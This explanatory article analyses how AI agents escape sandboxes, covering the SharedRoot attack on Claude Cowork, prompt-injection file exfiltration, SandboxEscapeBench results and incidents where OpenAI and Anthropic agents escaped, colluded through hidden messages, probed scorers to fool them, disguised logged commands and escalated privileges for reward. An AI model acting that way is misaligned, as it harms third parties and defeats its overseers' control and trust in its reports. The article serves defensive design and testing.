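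### How SharedRoot exposed the Mac's files

In July 2026, Accomplish AI published the attack on Cowork described earlier, which it named SharedRoot. The attack depended on a writable mount of the Mac's entire file system that reportedly only root in the guest could see. A root process in the guest, coworkd, gave the session access to the folders the user had connected. Sharing the whole disk once may have made it easier to add folders later, but Accomplish AI does not explain Anthropic's choice in its published remarks.

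To become root in the guest, the agent first created a user namespace and a private network. The Hacker News explains that this gave it network administration rights inside the namespace, which let it reach kernel code that an ordinary account normally cannot use.

That code contained CVE-2026-46331, a flaw in the part of Linux that edits network packets. The kernel keeps file contents in memory, and several processes can share one copy. Before changing shared contents for one process, the kernel should make a private copy. According to SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026), the flawed code calculated how much to copy before determining how much it would change, so a write could alter the shared data. A privileged helper in the guest, acting as a confused deputy, then executed altered data, which gave the agent guest root.

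With root access in the guest, the agent could use the existing mount. The hypervisor still separated the two kernels, but it could not protect the host files that Cowork had deliberately shared with the guest.

SOCRadar reports that the Linux kernel's developers scored the Linux flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10, and Ubuntu scored it at 6.7. Those scores rate the flaw in general, but the damage in Cowork depended on the mount. In a guest with one shared folder, the same flaw would have exposed only that folder on the host.

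#### Anthropic's description and the researchers' result

Accomplish AI's result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that nothing else was visible. Anthropic may have meant what an ordinary session account could see. The statement would then be true of normal use but not of strict separation, which assumes that the agent has root. Anthropic was also describing Cowork's first version, and Cowork's file sharing may have changed when the agent loop moved to the host. Accomplish AI's demonstration is stronger evidence about the local version it tested than a general description is, but it covered one Mac, and the researchers did not establish whether the attack works on Windows.

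The accounts also differ on whether the problem was fixed. The Hacker News mentions a patch but later says Anthropic closed the report without issuing a fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* refers to users exposed before the issue "was addressed," and Techzine refers to those who used Cowork locally before Anthropic's update.

According to SOCRadar's summary of the researchers' technical disclosure, Anthropic classed the report as "Informative" and treated the recommended changes as defence in depth, meaning extra protection rather than repairs to a vulnerability. The update mentioned in news reports was most likely the switch to running sessions in the cloud by default, which moved most new work off the local virtual machine but did not repair the local design. A kernel patch would block this particular way of gaining root in the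 guest but leave the mount in place. On 21 July, Ubuntu still listed several of its kernel versions as vulnerable or awaiting a fix.

According to Anthropic's architecture overview, the local design remains available for existing desktop deployments, though on the Pro and Max plans only for tasks started on the device before 6 October 2026. In Claude for Government, Anthropic still runs Cowork's commands in a virtual machine on the user's computer. SOCRadar advises operators to check the guest's kernel, because the desktop application's version number does not show whether the kernel has the flaw. SOCRadar found no confirmed use of SharedRoot by attackers.

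#### Sharing less with the guest

Accomplish AI recommends disabling unprivileged user namespaces in the guest, tightening its seccomp filter and preventing it from loading unneeded kernel modules. These changes would have blocked this route to guest root. But Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI expects similar flaws to keep appearing in the same part of Linux, and says anyone who relies on patches is "structurally one bug behind."

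Mounting only the connected folders protects the other files even if the agent becomes root. Accomplish AI suggests a read-only mount of the whole disk as a weaker alternative, but the agent could still read SSH keys and private documents. Cowork also offers a mode that lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them. This guards against some accidents, but the agent can still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them.

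Cloud sessions go further by running both the agent loop and its code on Anthropic's servers, in a sandbox that Anthropic destroys after the session. The desktop application still acts as a deputy on the user's computer. When the agent needs a local file or the browser, it sends a request to the application, which checks the user's permissions and allows access only to connected folders. A kernel flaw in the cloud sandbox does not by itself expose the Mac, but the application has to check every request correctly.

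### Symbolic links that lead out of a shared folder

A symbolic link is a small file that points to another path. If an agent creates one in a shared folder, the link may lead to different places for guest and host programs. A guest program looks for the path among the guest's files, which is usually harmless, but a host program looks for it among the host's files and opens whatever is there with its own permissions.

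Suppose a host tool may write only to the project folder, and the agent asks it to edit a file called notes. If notes is a symbolic link to the developer's shell start-up file, a check of the name alone will pass because notes is in the project, and the tool will edit the start-up file. Anthropic therefore says that a program must follow the link before checking the real destination.

Even this order can fail if the agent changes the link after the check but before the tool opens the file, which is the same kind of race that affected runc. On Linux, a program can prevent this by having the kernel open a file only if its path stays inside a given folder, which combines the check and the opening into one operation.

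Claude Code had a related flaw on macOS. *Claude Code below 2.1.251* (rulestack, 2026) reports that a sandboxed command could make Claude Code's editing tool change a file outside the project folder. The editing tool ran outside the sandbox, so it could write where the command could not. Updating to version 2.1.251 or later fixes this flaw. Running the whole harness inside a boundary also limits the damage from similar undiscovered flaws.

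### Local services that act on request

The Docker daemon is the best-known example of a local service that gives an agent more power than its own process has. Cohen and colleagues list others that developers often run, including package managers, build services, device emulators and databases. If a sandbox blocks file access but allows requests to such a service, the host's protection depends on how well the service checks those requests.

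Many developers sign Git commits with a key kept in an SSH agent. Claude Code's sandbox blocks the connection to the SSH agent, so signing fails. On macOS, a user can let sandboxed commands connect to the SSH agent's socket, but then any of them can use it to sign something or log in to a server.

The user can instead let the commit command run outside the sandbox. Git may then run hook scripts kept among the project's ordinary files, where the agent can edit them, and Anthropic warns that these scripts also run outside the sandbox. Committing by hand in a normal terminal carries the same risk unless the developer checks the scripts first. Opening the socket puts the host's files at less risk, and some SSH agents can ask the user to confirm each use of a key.

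Cowork's service on Windows had a different weakness. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) summarises the security company Armadin's finding that this host service, which starts commands in the virtual machine, accepted security settings from its caller. One setting let the caller run a command as an existing guest account, including root, instead of a new unprivileged one. Another replaced the list of permitted network addresses with one that allowed everything. SiliconANGLE (2026) writes that the service relied on each client to respect the separation between sessions.

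Anthropic does not consider this a security issue, because an attacker must already be able to run code on the Windows host. That objection is fair for the host's own files, since such an attacker usually already has the user's rights. However, the attacker can also work inside the virtual machine, where Anthropic confirms that a company's security software cannot inspect activity.

The remedy for services an agent needs is to offer a few fixed operations and not let requests specify security settings. For example, a service might sign commits for one repository without allowing server logins. If a service cannot be limited this way, the sandbox can give the agent its own copy inside the boundary, as Docker Sandboxes does with Docker.

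### What an allowed network service grants

An agent that is allowed to connect to a network address can use every function of the service it can reach there. The theft of files through Anthropic's own API, described earlier, was possible because the address that Cowork needed to reach the model also accepted file uploads.

TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* describes what appears to be the same attack, demonstrated by the security company PromptArmor. The hidden instructions were in a Word document that looked like a skill file, which users give Claude to tell it how to do a particular kind of task. According to TechNadu, the method resembled one that Rehberger had already reported for Claude Code and Anthropic had not fixed.

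The proxy that Anthropic introduced in response accepts only the session's own requests and blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch other data. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An agent with guest root might be able to alter the proxy there. In cloud sessions, all traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot reconfigure it.

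The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face similarly got out through an internal package service that they had permission to use. A package service for agents could allow them only to download approved packages. A database account that can only read a few tables is safer than one that can change them, and this restriction works better when the database enforces it than when it is just written in the agent's instructions.

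A list of allowed addresses may also restrict less network traffic than an administrator expects. In Claude for Government, the list applies to commands in Cowork and to the tool that fetches web pages, but not to web searches or connectors, which link Claude to services such as email. Connectors run on the host, outside the virtual machine. An agent with no other network access could still affect those services if its connectors allow it.

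Anthropic likewise tells Cowork users that isolation limits where Claude's code runs but not what Claude reads or does. Each connector therefore needs its own limits. Administrators can switch off individual tools in the connectors they add, and users cannot turn those tools back on. The Microsoft 365 connector always requires approval before it sends mail or changes a calendar, while its reading tools follow each user's approval settings.

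## Do these boundaries hold against current models?

The strongest models of 2026 can usually get out of a container with a known weakness when told to try. There is less evidence about boundaries without known weaknesses, and much of it comes from tests that went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic. In those tests, agents mostly got out through network services and open connections, but in one case they also broke through the kernel of the machine they were running on.

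In an early case from 2024, OpenAI was testing its o1 model on a hacking exercise. The model scanned the network, found that the test machine's Docker daemon accepted its requests, and used the daemon to start containers and read protected files. Marchand and colleagues, who retell the episode from OpenAI's documentation of the model, describe the Docker interface as misconfigured and mention no attack on the host's kernel. The boundary failed because the model could reach a privileged service.

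### How SandboxEscapeBench tests a model

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used SandboxEscapeBench, the set of 18 escape tasks mentioned earlier, to measure how reliably models escape. Four of the planted weaknesses are in orchestration, eight are in the container runtime or its settings, and six involve the kernel. To succeed, the model must read a secret text outside the container, in a virtual machine that keeps a successful escape from reaching the testers' own computers.

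The model has a shell in the container, usually as root. It is told to escape, but not which weakness to look for. It has an internet connection but no search tool.

Each model had five trials at each task. A trial ended at 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5. Two more experts did the same independently, and no two ratings of a task differed by more than two points.

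| Difficulty | Tasks | Planted weaknesses | Estimated time for an expert | Success of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Privileged container, exposed Docker socket, writable host folder | Under 10 minutes | Nearly all trials |
| 2 | 3 | Excess administrative capability, shared process namespace, over-privileged Kubernetes account | 10 to 30 minutes | Nearly all trials |
| 3 | 7 | Other excess capabilities, known flaws in runc and the kernel | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% of trials |
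| 4 | 2 | Known flaws in Kubernetes | 30 to 60 minutes | None |
| 5 | 3 | Known flaws in the kernel and in CRI-O, another container runtime | 1 to 2 hours | None |

### The first results

The first round covered nine models. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both escaped in 40% of trials at level 3 and in none above it, so they must have escaped in nearly all trials at the two easiest levels.

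The 49% used here for Opus 4.5 is the share of individual trials that succeeded. The paper's later update gives 56% and does not explain the difference. The higher figure may be the share of tasks the model solved at least once, since 10 out of 18 tasks is 56%.

No model succeeded at level 4 or 5, but those levels had five tasks, so each model had only about 25 trials. A model with an 11% chance of success in each trial would fail all 25 about one time in 20. Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of successes at one token limit does not prove that a model cannot exploit a weakness.

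The easiest tasks matter most for ordinary users because they resemble mistakes developers make when setting up agents in a hurry. An owner can fix all six weaknesses at levels 1 and 2 by changing settings. The planted software flaws became public between 2016 and 2024, so a properly updated machine should have none of them. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, every successful breakout in the first round used a weakness that was already public.

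Some low scores reflect reluctance as much as inability. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its trials, well below the older GPT-5's rate. In 92% of its failures, it stopped before using up its tokens, and it often asked for authorisation partway through a task. Opus 4.5 never gave up early. This reluctance may disappear with a different prompt or a later version of the model.

Marchand and colleagues also repeated the tests with GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 after telling them which weakness was present. Early in a trial, the hint helped both models greatly. With more tokens, it still about doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but hardly helped GPT-5. This suggests that finding the weakness was a large part of the difficulty for Opus 4.5. A published security advisory may give an agent similar help on an unpatched machine.

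### Claude Mythos Preview solves every task

Newer models made the first results out of date within months. Marchand and colleagues tested several of them with a limit of 100 million tokens per trial, forty times the original limit. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all 18 tasks at least once.

The model failed in 14 trials. If all 90 trials counted, it succeeded in the other 76, or about 84%. In all 14 failures, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model had damaged it while attempting an exploit. The public tasks therefore no longer show the limit of this model's abilities. The paper has no results for the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since built.

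Crashes were also common with the other newer models, accounting for 65% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and 47% of GPT-5.5's. The researchers identified 75 crashes across all the newer models. In 18 of them, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, typically after an attack on its kernel. On a shared machine, even a failed escape could interrupt everyone's work.

The researchers count a crash as a failure because, in a real deployment, it would attract attention and stop the agent from acting. This is reasonable if somebody investigates the crash, but many operators configure their systems to restart crashed containers automatically, which may give the agent another attempt.

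The token limit rose at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better models. In the first round, each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The newer models' results levelled off on the harder tasks, but Marchand and colleagues attribute this largely to crashes.

### What repeated attempts add

Many trials in the first round cost only about a dollar, so an attacker can afford to try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 40% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one escape in five attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

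The 92% figure assumes that the model has the same 40% chance of solving every task, but the benchmark's 40% is an average over seven different tasks. If some tasks are harder than others, the true figure is lower. For example, a model that always solves four tasks out of ten and never solves the other six also averages 40%, but extra attempts don't help it, so its chance of solving a randomly chosen task stays at 40%.

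The figures for Opus 4.5 suggest how large the error can be. If 56% is the share of tasks it solved at least once, and these included the six easiest, it solved four of the seven level 3 tasks. That is 57% after five attempts, far below 92%.

Attempts may also depend on one another. A model that lacks some piece of knowledge will lack it every time, which makes repetition less useful. But an agent that keeps notes, or several agents that share what they learn, can do better on later attempts than the formula predicts.

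The probability that matters to an operator is that of an escape from their own setup, which usually nobody knows. If the setup has nothing the agent can exploit, the probability is zero however many times the agent tries. Even a small probability can be serious for a company that runs many agents. If each of a thousand agents independently had a 1 in 200 chance of escaping, at least one would almost certainly escape.

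### Unknown flaws, hypervisors and monitored systems

SandboxEscapeBench measures what happens once a weakness is present, so it cannot show how likely escape is from a patched and carefully configured container. It tests only known flaws so that models can be compared on a fixed set. The published results also exclude a private set of tasks that AISI keeps for its own tests.

The tests also exclude escapes through the hypervisor. The Trail of Bits test described earlier shows that agents can escape from ordinary virtual machines, but it does not give a success rate comparable with the benchmark's.

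Nobody monitored the benchmark's containers for attacks, so a noisy attempt that succeeded there might fail on a system where somebody notices and responds. But the benchmark could also understate what models can do, because its simple test harness gave them no web search or memory of earlier attempts.

Finally, the models tried to escape because the testers told them to, so the tests do not show whether an agent would try uninvited. Real incidents are more informative about that. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. The count includes agents that acted against their users' intentions or faked results, as well as agents that broke out of test environments, so it does not show how often boundaries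 fail.

### Security-testing agents with too many privileges

A boundary can also fail against a human attacker who uses the agent to reach the host. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 popular open-source agents that test other people's systems for security weaknesses. It assumes that the attacker controls the system being tested and wants to take over the computer of the person running the agent.

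In the researchers' attack, misleading material on the tested system leads the agent to run the attacker's code in its own working environment. The material contains no explicit injected instructions and appears to be part of the job. The attack worked on all 12 agents, and the researchers describe it as nearly certain to succeed even when the agent uses a leading model such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

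Ten of the 12 agents then gave the attacker a way to compromise the host. Three of the ten had no operating-system sandbox, so the attacker reached the host as soon as the code ran. Excluding those three gives a fairer figure for containers, seven out of nine. The paper lists one of the seven results as network access instead of code running on the host. The researchers found no reliable way to the host from the other two agents, Artemis and STRIX.

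The paper attributes this to weak separation between the agents' parts and to excess privileges. Many of these agents run their commands in one container and the harness in another. An attacker who moves from the command container to the harness container can often find access keys there, or change the agent's program to keep control after the command container is reset. Eleven of the 12 agents exposed secrets such as the keys for their language models.

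Careless operation does not explain the results, because the researchers switched on optional sandboxes and guardrails, replaced default passwords and assumed that the operator cleaned the containers after every job. But the tools they tested are specialist ones that deliberately connect to hostile systems, so the proportion may not apply to ordinary coding agents. It is still discouraging that developers of hacking tools left such routes open.

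### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. They reached the internet through an internal package service, so the network limit was the first boundary to fail.

The attack took longer than the hour that GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) gives for the escape. OpenAI's later technical report shows that agents had been probing the same service since at least May and first used it to reach the internet on 26 May. Some had full control of it by the end of June. The agents that escaped in July ran a model trained partly during this period, so the model may have learned some of the approach in training.

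On 9 July, two agents separately gained root in the virtual machine around their containers. OpenAI does not say how, so it is unclear whether they exploited a kernel flaw. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet from the virtual machine, but OpenAI's controls on outgoing connections blocked it. Those controls were outside the virtual machine, and they held until the agent exploited the package service, which it was permitted to use.

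The agents then compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its production workers (the processes that serve its datasets) and gained root access on at least one production machine. According to OpenAI, they used flaws in Hugging Face's systems and credentials they had found exposed on the internet.

#### The kernel breach on 19 July

About a week later, OpenAI's agents did breach a host kernel. They adapted a published exploit for a recent Linux flaw, escaped from a container belonging to the package service and became root on the host machine. They then gained administrator control of the cluster, the group of machines that Kubernetes manages. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

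This breach is strong evidence against relying on a shared kernel to contain agents with hacking skills. It happened in a company's working infrastructure, and nobody had planted the kernel flaw for a test. However, the flaw was already public, so the breach does not show that the agents could have found a new one, although they had found new flaws in the package service.

OpenAI has since required all agents in this research environment to run in microVMs, which would make an attack like the one on 19 July harder. It also removed the package service and restricted network access, to close the earlier route to the internet.

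#### Why so many agents tried

Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task and a large token allowance kept looking for other ways to get credit.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by leaving them in the package service. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

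Because the agents cooperated, one cannot treat a thousand of them as a thousand independent attempts. When one agent found working credentials or a new exploit, it posted them for the others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results would help the rest. On 19 July, agents using a different model also benefited from earlier work. They found signing keys that previous agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access.

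OpenAI's review of its training records also found a smaller case of privilege escalation. An agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time, but the website's interface didn't allow this. The agent discovered that its browser was running as root, used it to rewrite the sudo rules, and changed the time with its new rights. It received a reward for completing the task, which may have encouraged similar behaviour later. The boundary inside the test environment failed because the browser had more rights than it needed. OpenAI does not report a kernel breach.

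### OpenAI's monitoring before the breach

OpenAI's systems had monitoring, unlike the benchmark's containers. An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet around 26 May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about an agent scanning the network. Staff traced the alert to ExploitGym and decided they did not need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

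The package service stopped working on 4 July under heavy use by the agents. While restoring it, staff found that somebody had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter limits and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym only after another alert, on 19 July.

The monitoring detected several steps of the attack but did not contain it, because people misjudged the alerts. OpenAI says that its current system, which also examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but the company is judging the system on an attack it already understands, which does not show how the system would handle a different attack or whether staff would respond in time.

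Monitoring also depends on trustworthy records. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of them, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two reports may describe different records, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about any log an agent can influence.

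OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a later experiment, agents using the instructions and harness from its products were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. This suggests that ordinary users face a much lower risk of such behaviour, although the containers were no harder to escape.

### Anthropic's open internet connection

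OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so three organisations were affected.

The network limit failed here too, but Claude did not have to bypass it. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, had left the machines with an internet connection that neither company knew about. Claude used it to attack outside systems, mostly with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic reports no deliberate attempt to escape the test environment and mentions no breach of a host kernel.

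The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access and that everything was a simulation, which gave it a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. In one test, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but did not stop.

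Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python, where it stayed available for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. It had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet connection was real, but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.

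The third model, an internal research prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign about newer models, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases are too few to establish a trend.

The connection was already open, so the rate of six in 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, does not measure Claude's chance of defeating a boundary. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic found them only when it reviewed the transcripts in July. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

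## How would one build and test a strictly separated agent?

Suppose a developer wants an agent to work on a web application on a Linux laptop. The agent has to edit the project, install packages, run the application's containers and query a test database. Under strict separation, the developer assumes that the agent is hostile and has root on its side of the boundary, so they can give it root there from the start and concentrate on limiting what it can reach.

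### A virtual machine with its own Docker and database

The developer creates a virtual machine from a clean image, with a fixed amount of memory, processor time and disk space. The package manager, Docker Engine and the test database all run inside it, so an agent that controls the Docker daemon controls only the virtual machine. A malicious installation script can wreck the virtual machine and a runaway build can fill its disk, but neither affects the laptop.

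Running the database in the guest also avoids opening a route to the host. The web development company makandra says that reaching a local database from Claude Code's sandbox is tricky. When the agent and database both run in the virtual machine, the agent can connect through localhost. The database should contain invented data, because the agent can read all of it.

The harness runs in the virtual machine too, so its file tools, hooks and MCP servers have the same outer limits as its shell commands. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does the opposite in Inspect, its framework for testing models. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. This keeps the test program out of the agent's reach, which matters when the results must be trustworthy. But Inspect then has to process whatever a hostile sandbox sends back,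 and AISI is already considering attacks on Inspect's own code by that route. A coding harness is safer inside the virtual machine because its tools would otherwise act directly on the developer's files.

On a computer that cannot run virtual machines, gVisor is a possible substitute. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran Docker inside a gVisor sandbox for an agent that executes code. They gave the sandbox every Linux capability, but these apply only to the system gVisor presents, not to the host. They also had to loosen gVisor's settings to allow raw network packets and sockets in shared host folders, so this setup needs more checking than an ordinary gVisor container.

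### A host account with few rights

The virtual machine monitor is an ordinary program on the host, and desktop products usually run it under the developer's account. An agent that took over the monitor could then access the developer's files. In this design, a launcher starts the monitor under a separate account that can use KVM and its own virtual disk but cannot read the developer's home folder. The account has no sudo entry and is not in the docker group.

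This contains a flaw in one of the monitor's emulated devices but, like Firecracker's jailer, does little against a flaw in KVM.

### One read-only mount

The simplest way to share the project is to let the virtual machine write to the developer's folder, but the editor on the host might then run a task or an interpreter that the agent planted there. Docker Sandboxes has a clone mode that avoids this. According to Docker, it mounts the repository read-only in the virtual machine, and the agent works on a private copy inside that machine.

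The same arrangement suits this project, but the host must enforce the read-only rule, because guest root can change any rule the guest enforces. The host must also share only this folder, or an agent with guest root could do what SharedRoot did in Claude Cowork.

When the agent has finished, the developer fetches its commits with Git, which does not copy hooks or Git settings from the agent's repository. The commits may still contain editor tasks, build scripts or instruction files for agents, so a check on the host holds back changes to such files until the developer has read them. The developer tests the changed application in a second virtual machine, because running it on the laptop would give the agent's code the developer's permissions.

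The agent can still ruin its copy of the project or write code with a subtle security flaw. It can also read the project's entire history, including any password somebody committed by mistake.

### No host sockets and no real keys

The virtual machine gets no connection to the host's Docker daemon, SSH agent, clipboard or display. The virtual network also needs care, because it can expose services that listen only on the laptop itself. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), the original account of the escape tests described earlier, reports that the agent found it could reach the host's printing service through the virtual machine's networking software. The service had a known flaw that let an attacker overwrite files as root, but AppArmor blocked the paths the agent needed to finish the attack.

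A firewall on the laptop blocks every connection from the virtual machine to the host except those to one proxy. This keeps the agent from escaping through a carelessly configured or vulnerable service on the host.

The proxy also holds the key for the language model. As in Docker's sandboxes, the agent sees only a placeholder, and the proxy looks up the real key after checking the destination. The agent can still run up a bill, so the developer should use a separate key with a spending limit. The agent needs no key for the code repository because the developer signs and uploads the commits from the host.

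### A short list of destinations

The agent needs three outside services: the model, a package registry and a registry of container images. The proxy lets the agent download from the two registries but not upload to them. It also removes any key the agent includes in a request to the model and inserts the developer's own, which prevents the kind of theft that worked against Cowork through Anthropic's API. Domain name lookups go through the proxy too, because a program can hide stolen data in the names it looks up. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted servers for this reason.

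An agent can misuse an open network without any attacker. In one of Perot and Chen's demonstrations, an agent took a screenshot of a website but couldn't show it in the chat window, so it uploaded the screenshot to a temporary image-hosting service and replied with the link. The screenshot showed a public page, so nothing leaked, but the agent could have done the same with a screenshot of customer records.

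The proxy is a host program that a hostile guest can send requests to, so it too runs under an account with few rights. It should also be established software where possible. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp filters in its products have been dependable, while its own custom-built proxy failed.

### No way to run on the host instead

The launcher checks that the firewall, proxy and mount are in place before it starts the agent. If anything is missing, it exits with an error. The laptop has no copy of the harness outside the virtual machine, so a script that tries to continue without the sandbox cannot start the agent. This guards against the agent running unsandboxed while appearing to work normally, as when Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox because a dependency is missing.

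### The tests

The developer can test the design with harmless markers, such as a file containing a random string and a small service that records every connection. The developer runs each test from an ordinary account in the guest, then again as root.

| Test | Preparation on the host | Expected result from an ordinary guest account | Expected result with guest root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a marker file outside the mount | Put a random string in a file in the developer's home folder | The guest cannot find the string | The same, after root mounts every disk and folder it can find |
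| Write to a host configuration path | Record the contents of the developer's shell start-up file | The host's file does not change | The same |
| Write to the shared repository | Record a checksum of its files | The write fails | The write fails even after root tries to remount the folder as writable |
| Reach a host service | Start recording services on localhost and on the laptop's network address | Neither service records a connection | The same, after root changes the guest's firewall and network settings |
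| Find a credential | Give the proxy a fake key | The guest's files and variables contain only the placeholder | The same for the guest's memory and whole disk |
| Use the network | Note which services the proxy allows | Approved downloads work; uploads and other addresses fail | The same, including connections that ignore the proxy settings |
| Start without a working sandbox | Disable the virtual machine, the firewall and the proxy in turn | The launcher exits with an error, and no agent command runs on the host | If root shuts down the guest during a task, the task stops and does not continue on the host |

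The tester should check the results on the host, because a command in the guest may report that it changed the shell start-up file when it only changed the guest's own file at the same path.

The table includes actions that should succeed, because a broken network would pass every test that checks only for blocked connections. Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a vendor's guide, makes this point and recommends using decoy data and an environment without production credentials.

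Checking an agent's settings cannot replace these tests, because similar settings can have opposite effects. In Claude Code's sandbox, an empty list of allowed domains means that no domain is approved yet. In the sandbox for Cortex Code, Snowflake's coding agent, an empty list allows every domain the user has not explicitly blocked.

### Repeating the tests with guest root

A tester can simulate an attacker gaining root in the guest without using an exploit, by logging in as root, turning off the guest's firewall and system-call filters, and running the tests again. If a result changes, the protection being tested depended on the guest. This test would have exposed the whole-disk mount behind SharedRoot.

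A tool can look for openings that the tester forgot. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* runs inside a sandbox and reports what it can reach, including local sockets. Its developers acknowledge that its fast mode can miss sockets in the folders it skips, and that the tool does not prevent an agent from rewriting the report. A person should therefore run the tool directly instead of asking the agent to run it.

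Tests with fixed answers also miss information that the designer never thought of as secret. UK AISI asked an OpenClaw agent to find out what it could about its sandbox, which could reach the network only through internal proxies. Without breaking the sandbox's boundary, the agent used domain names, certificates and other traces to work out the operator's full name and the institute's name, part of its cloud infrastructure and a timeline of its research. Before using the design for confidential work, the developer in the example could give a spare agent the same task and then remove revealing names from the image.

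### Flaws that the tests cannot find

Passing every test shows that the developer connected the parts correctly, but it provides almost no evidence about whether KVM, the monitor or the proxy has undiscovered flaws.

The Trail of Bits test shows how large this gap can be. The tester asked an agent based on GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a QEMU virtual machine on Debian 12, an older but still supported Linux release. After about an hour, the agent crashed the host while trying an exploit for a kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier. The tester counts this as an escape, though the exploit did not work cleanly. After a kernel update, the agent escaped by combining two flaws in a networking library. The library's developers had already fixed both, but Debian 12 did not yet include the fixes.

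The tester then built QEMU and the library from their latest source code, with only the features the test needed. Over about 12 hours, the agent found three previously unknown flaws and escaped again by combining them with a kernel flaw that Debian had not yet patched. Trail of Bits also ran the agent against Firecracker. The agent did not escape, but it crashed the host through kernel flaws that already had fixes.

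The result comes from one computer, and two details probably made the escapes easier. The agent ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there, so it could learn more about its target than an agent confined to the guest. The host's protections against processor flaws were also switched off, although the agent's attempt to exploit this was too unreliable. Still, the virtual machine was ordinary, and a developer could easily have believed it was safe.

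Repeated escape attempts can slightly reduce the uncertainty. If an agent fails to escape in 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3%, since an agent with that rate would fail all 100 roughly 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This limit applies only to the same agent, with the same time and tools, against the same software versions. A better model or a newly published flaw makes the result out of date.

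#### Patching

Updates would have removed the flaws behind the crash and the first full escape. They would also have broken the final chain of four flaws, one of which already had a fix, though the agent might have found another flaw to replace it. Trail of Bits now considers a distribution with rapid updates a requirement. The developer in the example therefore has to update the host's kernel, the monitor and the proxy promptly. Updating the guest's kernel matters less, because the design assumes that the agent already has root there.

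#### Short lifetimes

Deleting the virtual machine after each task interrupts a long attack and destroys any notes the agent saved on it. A two-hour limit would have stopped the 12-hour search, but not the exploit that crashed the host within an hour. The limit also helps less if the agent can leave notes for the next agent elsewhere, such as in the project's files.

#### A second layer

The separate host account limits what an agent can do after it takes over the monitor. AppArmor or SELinux rules for the monitor can limit the agent further, as AppArmor did when it blocked the attack through the printing service. Neither measure would reliably stop the final escape in the Trail of Bits test, because a KVM flaw gave the agent write access to the host's memory.

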